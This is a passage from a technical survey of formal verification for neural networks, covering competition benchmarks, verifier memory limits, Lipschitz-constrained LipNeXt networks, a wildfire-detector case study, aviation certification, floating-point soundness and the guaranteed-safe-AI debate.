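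Of the 124 unsolved queries in the regular track, 123 came from three image classifier benchmarks. The table shows these three benchmarks, the vision transformers from the extended track, and the three benchmarks with the largest networks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
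| Generated road pictures | 0.5 to 68 million | Five generator inputs | 21 of 21 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | Two inputs | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | All pixels | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | All pixels | 175 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | All pixels | 153 of 180 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All pixels | 125 of 200 |

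Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier solved every query on the largest network and failed most often on the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero and they take only two inputs. Some VGG16 queries let only a single pixel change, which keeps most neurons within very narrow ranges and probably helps explain the result.

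The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their developers simplified them to make verification easier. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 125 cases and timed out or stopped without a result in the other 75.

The people who proposed the benchmarks selected the queries, so these percentages do not describe typical images. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, they removed images that a simple pass of linear relaxation could already certify. For the transformers, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. A verifier could therefore settle a higher share of all test images.

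The size of the largest network in the competition has not grown recently. VGG16 has been included since 2022 and was still the largest network in 2026. The vision transformers that year still had at most 76,000 parameters.

### Few benchmarks concern semantic changes

Judging by their descriptions, only three of the 25 benchmarks in 2025 tested robustness to a semantic change, and all three were used again in 2026. One is the distribution-shift benchmark described earlier, whose generator shears handwritten digits. The other two are safeNLP, which covers rewordings of a sentence, and MetaRoom, which covers camera movement. Two more benchmarks vary the inputs of an image generator, but their specifications concern a distance estimate and a steering command.

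α,β-CROWN solved almost every query in the three semantic benchmarks:

- On sheared digits, it found 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples for 72 queries.
- On safeNLP, it found 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples for 1,080 queries. In 60% of the regions, then, the classifier gave the wrong answer at some point, though that point need not correspond to a real sentence.
- On MetaRoom, it found 94 proofs and 5 counterexamples for 100 queries.

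The MetaRoom result is less impressive than it looks because it covers only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Its developers also convert each movement into a separate range for every pixel, which discards the information about how pixels change together that makes semantic changes easier to verify. The networks have between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters and take images of 32 × 56 pixels as input.

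The contest also produced evidence that a search can miss failures even in a very small network. SobolBox, one of the 2025 tools, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports a specification as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, whose networks have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, SobolBox reported 795 specifications as true under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of up to a millionth, 382 of those answers (48%) counted as wrong.

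A similar problem affected NNV, which uses a probabilistic method for some large networks. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. NNV came first on this benchmark under the strict rule, but with the small tolerance, exactly 19 of its answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

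### What fills a verifier's memory

Time is one limit on verification, and the memory of the graphics processor is another. A verifier based on linear relaxation has to store three main things:

- the network's weights
- the coefficients of the linear bounds, which it updates as it works backwards through the layers
- the slopes α of the lines below the unstable neurons.

The number of slopes grows quickly because a verifier can use a different slope for the same neuron in each bound it computes, in each case that branch and bound creates. A network with 2,000 unstable neurons and 99 wrong classes to rule out would need 198,000 slopes for the final layer's bounds in one case. If the verifier handles 4,096 cases at once, it needs about 811 million slopes, which take up over three gigabytes. It may also need slopes for the bounds on neurons in earlier layers.

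In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to relieve the memory limit by splitting α,β-CROWN across two GPUs, adapting two techniques for training large models.

*Tensor parallelism* splits both the weights and the bound coefficients between the processors. On a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, this cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. A verifier can therefore compute linear bounds for a billion-parameter network if the network is shallow enough. But the experiment did not test whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. In deeper networks, the technique relied on interval bounds at some inner layers, which caused the severe loss of precision described earlier.

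*Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the stored weights across processors. The processors assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before the verifier processes that layer, and delete it immediately afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one processor. For a four-layer network with 8,192 neurons per layer, peak memory fell from 14.8 to 9.8 gigabytes.

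These savings disappeared in branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights. With 4,096 cases at once, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the weights. Splitting the weights could therefore save almost nothing, and the extra communication raised peak memory slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes on each processor.

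The most notable proof was of a robustness specification for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier from the competition, a ResNet with 19 convolutional layers. The verifier completed it by adjusting the slopes, without splitting into cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimated that the weights took 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes. A single processor also completed the proof, with peak memory use of 4,611 megabytes, compared with 4,642 on each processor when two were used. The experiment therefore showed that the technique works on convolutional networks, but it did not prove anything that a single processor could not.

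Verifying a vision transformer from the competition took even more memory relative to the model's size. Its weights take up 0.3 megabytes, but verification needed 1,020 megabytes on each processor, over 3,000 times as much.

Handling fewer cases at once saves memory but takes longer. On the digit classifier, reducing the batch from 4,096 cases to 512 cut peak memory use from 1,537 to 212 megabytes. This doesn't help with the ResNet, where the slopes filled 4 gigabytes before any splitting. If the slopes in a billion-parameter model also took about 40 times as much memory as the weights, they would need around 170 gigabytes for a single case. The figure could be much higher, because the number of slopes depends on the number of neurons multiplied by the number of bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes themselves between processors.

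### Different estimates of the size limit

Published figures for the largest network that verifiers can handle range from tens of thousands of parameters to over a hundred million. They differ so much partly because they measure different things. Manino and colleagues counted neurons and reported proofs for some networks with more than a million, while the competition counts parameters and its record is 138 million. A convolutional filter applies the same few parameters at many positions, so a network can have far more neurons than its parameter count suggests.

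The type of network matters just as much. For transformers, the competition's verifiers already struggle at 76,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues certified a text transformer with about 14 million parameters, but only for very small changes to one word's embedding. Results also depend on the time limit. A single query can take several days, according to the proposal for one of the 2025 benchmarks, but that benchmark deliberately allows very little time.

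The point at which verifiers fail therefore depends on the network's design and training, how many inputs may vary, and by how much. Networks designed from the start to be easy to bound can be certified at much larger sizes than the limits above.

### LipNeXt and networks with a built-in limit

In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained ImageNet classifiers with one and two billion parameters and gave deterministic certificates for pixel-distance balls. Their result is the main counterexample to researchers' frequent claim that billion-parameter networks are too large for such certificates. They avoided bound propagation by designing the network so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

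Lipschitz constants multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers can double the distance between two inputs, the upper bound for the whole network is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A margin of 2 would then guarantee robustness only within a distance of less than a billionth. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is 1 at any depth.

An *orthogonal* layer has this property because it only rotates or reflects its list of inputs. For example, take the layer that turns (x, y) into

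(0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

For example, one orthogonal layer maps (3, 1) to (1, 3) and (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2). The inputs are a distance of 1 apart, and so are the outputs, since √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. An ordinary layer stretches some directions more than others, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound unless every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Orthogonal layers preserve all distances, so they don't loosen the bound in this way.

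The other parts of LipNeXt must not increase distances either:

- In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. Two numbers are never further apart after taking absolute values than before.
- To combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, the network shifts some features by one position up, down, left or right. Shifting numbers around does not change the distance between two lists. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.
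- At the end, the network squares each feature's values across all positions, adds them up and takes the square root. This cannot increase distances either.

Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 62% because the network could no longer relate one part of a picture to another.

Certifying a picture then takes one ordinary run of the network, while randomized smoothing needs thousands. If the list of scores moves no further than the input does, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 per unit of distance. The earlier stop sign, with a margin of 2.3, would therefore keep its label within a distance of 2.3/√2, or about 1.6. As with most verifiers, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic.

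### Keeping the layers orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each weight, and the resulting matrix is no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and computed an orthogonal one from it at every step, which is slow for large layers. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation. The exact formula for this rotation is an infinite sum, but training steps on large models are so small that the first few terms are usually enough. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

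The extra parameters help because a network that cannot stretch distances has trouble fitting its training data. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) identified this limited capacity as a main weakness of earlier designs. Adding eight fully connected layers to one such design raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4%. Training on artificial images also helped, probably because they were easier to classify than real ones and so left the network more capacity for robustness.

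### Results on ImageNet

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each distance, so the results for the two distances in the same row come from different networks. An asterisk marks networks trained with additional artificial images.

| Network | Parameters | Distance 36/255 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
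| Improved LiResNet* | 83 million | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet* | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At distance 1, LipNeXt had more than twice the ordinary accuracy of earlier work of this kind and 8 points more certified accuracy. At the smaller distance, the best LipNeXt network had 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but only half a point more certified accuracy. BRONet benefited from artificial training pictures, so LipNeXt's lead might be larger with the same data.

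Certified accuracy grows slowly with network size. Doubling the parameters from one billion to two billion added 0.9 percentage points at the smaller distance and 1.3 at the larger. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 features, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. With 2,048 features, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

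LipNeXt therefore disproves the general claim that billion-parameter networks cannot be certified. It offers no way to certify the large models already in use, because their layers have no such limit built in. A developer who wants this kind of certificate has to choose the design before training and accept lower accuracy. The best LipNeXt network reaches 57%, well below the 80 to 86% of the stronger ImageNet classifiers in earlier sections.

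The design also leaves out attention, which nearly all large language models depend on, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports that vision transformers using a modified attention step with a known Lipschitz bound had lower certified accuracy than convolutional networks. The paper suggests that loose bounds on attention were the main reason.

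### What a distance of 1 means for brightness

LipNeXt's certificates cover pixel-distance balls, so applying them to a semantic change requires calculating the pixel distance between the original and changed pictures. Hu and colleagues do not state the size of their ImageNet pictures or the scale of the pixel values, so the following calculation assumes the common size of 224 × 224 pixels and values from 0 to 1.

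Such a picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Adding the same amount b to all of them moves the picture a distance of

√(150,528 × b²) ≈ 388b.

A certificate at distance 1 therefore covers brightness shifts of up to 1/388, or about 0.0026. Ordinary digital pictures store each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so this certificate covers about two-thirds of a step, and a certificate at distance 36/255 covers less than a tenth. Neither covers a full step, which is the smallest uniform brightness change a stored picture can undergo.

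Distance 1 would cover a somewhat larger shift in smaller pictures. At 64 × 64 pixels, the shift would be 0.009, or 2.3 steps, which is still too small for most people to notice.

This limits what the certificate guarantees, but it doesn't show that the network fails when a picture gets brighter. The ball contains every change within the same distance, including patterns chosen to confuse the network, and a uniform shift is only one of them. TSS instead smooths over the brightness setting itself, and its probabilistic certificates covered shifts of up to 40% for 70% of ImageNet test pictures.

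A network like LipNeXt could still help prove robustness to brightness over a useful range. Because its Lipschitz constant is known, a grid of tests can cover the whole range, as in the first section. If each tested picture has a certificate at distance 1, the tests can be about 0.0052 apart. A range from −0.1 to 0.1 would then take 39 runs of the network and give a deterministic proof. However, all 39 pictures would need a certificate, and only 22.4% of ordinary test pictures had one at that distance. Hu and colleagues report results only for pixel-distance balls, so it is unclear how many pictures could be certified over the whole brightness range.

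## From a proof about a model to a claim about a deployed system

A certificate describes what one network computes on a stated set of inputs, but people who rely on a fire detector or an aircraft need to know how the whole system will behave. Several companies have tried verification on networks from their own products, and their results show how much about the whole system a certificate leaves unproven.

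### A wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, June 2026) reports on an infrared fire-detection system that the defence company Elbit Systems is considering for use on aircraft. One network picks out suspicious regions of the picture. A second network receives a crop of 25 × 25 pixels from two successive frames and scores whether a new fire has appeared, and the system raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Refaeli and colleagues verified the second network, which has three convolutional layers and 92,481 parameters. They used 2,011 crops from real flights without fires and added an artificial fire signal to the second frame of each.

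The first property they tested is that a stronger fire should not lower the score. If b is the background, t is the fire signal and f is the network, the specification is

f(b + s × t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s between 1 and 2.

The picture changes linearly with s, so a single added layer can represent the change. α,β-CROWN settled every case within five minutes on one ordinary processor. It proved the property for 56% of the crops and found a counterexample for the other 44%.

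The property would fail if the score fell from 0.95 to 0.94, even though the system would probably still raise the alert. A proof would also allow the score to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fall to 0.7 as the fire grew stronger, because the specification compares each score only with the first one.

The second property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a block of 5 × 5 pixels. Manufacturing variations make the spread differ slightly between sensors of the same model. The specification requires the score to stay at or above the alert threshold for every position of the fire within the central pixel, every amount of blur in the manufacturing range, and every intensity in the operating range.

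The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that computes the blur, but verifiers do not handle some of its operations well. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate the function and placed that network in front of the detector.

| | Stronger fire | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
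| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 4 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Hardware for each case | One processor | One graphics processor |

The blur test timed out in 62% of cases, with a limit of four hours each. The paper gives an average solving time of 36 minutes, but this figure counts every timeout as zero. Counting four hours for each timeout gives an average of about 3.1 hours, or some 6,200 hours of graphics processor time in total. (The paper also states that the blur test used 1,698 crops, but the published outcomes add up to 2,011.)

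Refaeli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of settings and the structure of the property. As with changes described by a formula, each extra setting multiplies the number of slices to check. The imitation network also adds four layers, and any looseness in their bounds carries into the detector. Counterexamples took only 44 seconds to find on average, so the cases that timed out probably contain no easy-to-find failures, but they remain unproved.

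Even a successful blur proof depends on assumptions it doesn't prove. The imitation network's errors were below the sensor's noise level on the training and validation data, but nobody has proved a limit on the error between those samples. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify this network too. Each proof also covers only one background, and none covers the first network, which could fail to pass on the region that contains the fire.

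The developers trace counterexamples to particular background textures or fire patterns, then collect training data to correct the failures. Refaeli and colleagues think more work is needed before verification can become part of the standard development process, partly because industrial networks are often larger than this one.

### What aviation regulators would accept

In the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, explains why aviation's strict software rules do not fit neural networks well. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise and trace each part of the code to a requirement. But a few tests can exercise all the code of a neural network, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement, so neither method can reveal behaviour that training introduced by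 accident.

In a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) investigated whether formal methods could fill this gap. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance crews on the ground would use the estimate, so an error would have less immediate consequences than one in flight control.

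Cofer lists three properties that the project verified: stability, robustness and monotonicity. In aviation, *stability* means that small disturbances to an input do not cause large changes in the output. Verification researchers usually call this property robustness, but aviation engineers use *robustness* for behaviour near the limits of the conditions a system is designed for.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers at Collins verified an estimator of this kind. The requirements are *global*, meaning that they should hold for every possible input. To make verification practical, the engineers replaced each requirement with a set of *local* properties, each covering the region around one test example. They then combined bounds on the network's output with a simulation-based search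 for counterexamples. They left for future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one. Until that is known, proving every local property does not guarantee that the requirement holds for inputs outside those regions.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its main certification objectives. It did not recommend a particular tool, and said that the methods' scalability most needs further work, especially for models with many inputs.

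Cofer says that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs might be able to meet the requirements for critical functions, but that complex networks cannot yet do so. Cofer excludes images from the first group, and most of the semantic changes in earlier sections are changes to images. Kirov's 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes the industry's planned standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, as still under development.

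Verification has exposed unwanted behaviour in small aviation networks. Cofer and colleagues used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The aircraft always turned away, as intended, from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou on networks that detect faults in satellites, to measure how far an input can change before the output becomes unstable.

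### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the running program rounds, as the competition's organisers found when judging borderline cases. The program uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. So

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

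The order of additions therefore affects the result. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together. On some systems it can vary from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes *theoretical soundness*, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact result, from *practical soundness*, where they contain every result the deployed program could produce. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this makes them only theoretically sound. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic would not make it practically sound either, because it would still verify the formula and not the program.

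To test the consequences, Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its answers changed only under certain numerical conditions. One version, run on a graphics processor, was 98% accurate when it handled ten pictures at a time and almost always wrong when it handled one. All eight verifiers they tested detected the hidden behaviour in that version but missed it in two others. In one of these, a change of numerical precision triggered the wrong answers. In the other, the behaviour did not appear in any of the eight computing environments they tried, although a different order of additions would have produced it.

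These were deliberate attacks by someone who could change the network's weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also measured the effect on ordinary networks, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificates for test images on three normally trained image classifiers. False certificates did exist at much smaller radii, of around a millionth or less.

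Murray then changed the weights so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. The altered digit classifier was still 98% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for a network that its owner trained normally, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

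Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed program if it always uses the same known order of operations and precision, and the verifier follows that order and rounds outwards at each step. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

The other way is to add an allowance for rounding. An ordinary Lipschitz certificate requires the margin to be larger than L × ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the radius. Murray's method adds to L × ε a proved limit on the effect of rounding anywhere within the radius. If the margin is 0.5, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, then L × ε is 0.45, and the certificate still holds if the rounding allowance is below 0.05. On most of the networks Murray tested, the allowance ruled out few certificates, and each check took milliseconds. The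 theory covers fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU. Murray proved it in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is separate and unverified.

### Verifying the program itself

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. Tools that do this for ordinary software already exist, and they account for rounding and number formats. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on neural network code written in C.

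One of their examples is SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), an activation function that never decreases as x grows. The 32-bit version does decrease in places, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. An error of this size is usually harmless, but it can violate a specification that leaves no margin for error, such as the wildfire detector's first property, which compares two scores that are equal at s = 1.

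The benchmark has 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues knew the right verdict for each program in advance, because they had either built the program to have that verdict or tried every input. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

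Engineers have to choose between neural network verifiers, which can handle much larger networks but treat them as mathematical formulas, and software verifiers, which check the program that actually runs but fail on almost any network larger than a single layer.

### One definition for running and proving

File conversion, like rounding, can make the verified network differ from the deployed one. A developer usually writes a network in one framework, converts it to an exchange format, and gives the converted file to the verifier. If the conversion changes how the network handles the edges of an image or which words an attention step can use, the proof is correct for the converted network but may not hold for the deployed one.

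In *TorchLean*, George and colleagues try to remove this source of error by having developers define the network once, in the proof language Lean. TorchLean turns that definition into a graph of basic operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning. The same graph can then run on real numbers for proofs, intervals for bounds, or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. If a faster outside verifier supplies the bounds, Lean can check them against the graph, so users don't have to trust the verifier.

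This makes the assumptions explicit, but some remain. Fast execution still relies on GPU code that Lean does not verify. George and colleagues record the agreement between this code and the graph as an assumption to test.

The stricter forms of checking are also slow or weak so far. On 30 robustness problems for digit classifiers, the bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an outside solver proved 13. The solver's extra results would count as Lean-checked only after Lean replayed them, and even the replay used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about. In a separate test on a controller, one stage took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

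Specifications can also change meaning between tools. The annual verification competition had used a specification language without a well-defined syntax. Every team therefore wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 contest introduced a new version with a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

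### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to support much broader safety claims. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework for highly autonomous and general AI systems, as well as for systems in safety-critical settings. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
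- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

The guarantee can set an upper bound on the probability of harm without ruling harm out. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the system might behave differently in untested situations.

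The wildfire study has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the manufacturer's blur function, its specification is the alert threshold, and its verifier is α,β-CROWN. The runway-taxiing proof described earlier likewise combined a model of the camera with equations for the aircraft's motion.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be only as good as the model that connects those symbols to the world. Dickson argues that no sufficiently accurate model is available for many of the most serious threats from AI. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything dangerous would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence could do in a human body, and no such model exists.

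Defining harm formally is a separate problem. A perfect simulation of the world would predict what happens after an action, but someone would still have to define which outcomes count as harm. Robustness specifications avoid this by starting from a picture with a known label. The same approach does not work for an AI system that gives advice or runs a company, because a small change to an acceptable action can make it unacceptable.

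One reply to the modelling objection is that a world model can be conservative instead of exact. If nobody knows precisely how much blur a sensor adds, the model can include every amount within a measured range. Sound bounds inside a network work the same way and have the same drawback, because the proof fails if they allow too much. A conservative model must also include the true behaviour of the world, which is much easier to check for a sensor in a laboratory than for a society.

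Another reply is to check what an AI system proposes to do instead of proving something about the system itself. Cofer's slides describe a collision-avoidance demonstration built this way. A neural network proposes a new route, a separate program predicts where both aircraft will go, and a selector switches to a backup planner if the network's route looks unsafe. The tests included a deliberately defective network. This method doesn't require computing bounds on the network, so it could work for networks of any size. The safety claim then depends on the trajectory predictions, the selector and the backup planner all being reliable. It also requires a safe fallback, which an aircraft in open sky usually has but many other systems do not.

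The results from 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. In the wildfire study, laboratory measurements confirmed that the blur function was accurate to well within the sensor's noise, and the developers derived the alert threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms. Both the world model and the specification were therefore reasonable for that narrow task. The verifier was the weakest part, since it left most blur cases unsettled on a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. According to the work on rounding, a guarantee of this kind also requires the running program to match the network in the proof.

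AI could make proofs much easier to write. Murray used AI systems to develop the mathematics and the Rocq proofs for the rounding method, then personally audited the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. A person still had to judge whether the theorem was the right one. For a system that acts in the open world, a person would also have to judge the world model and the definition of harm, and Dickson doubts that anyone can supply either.
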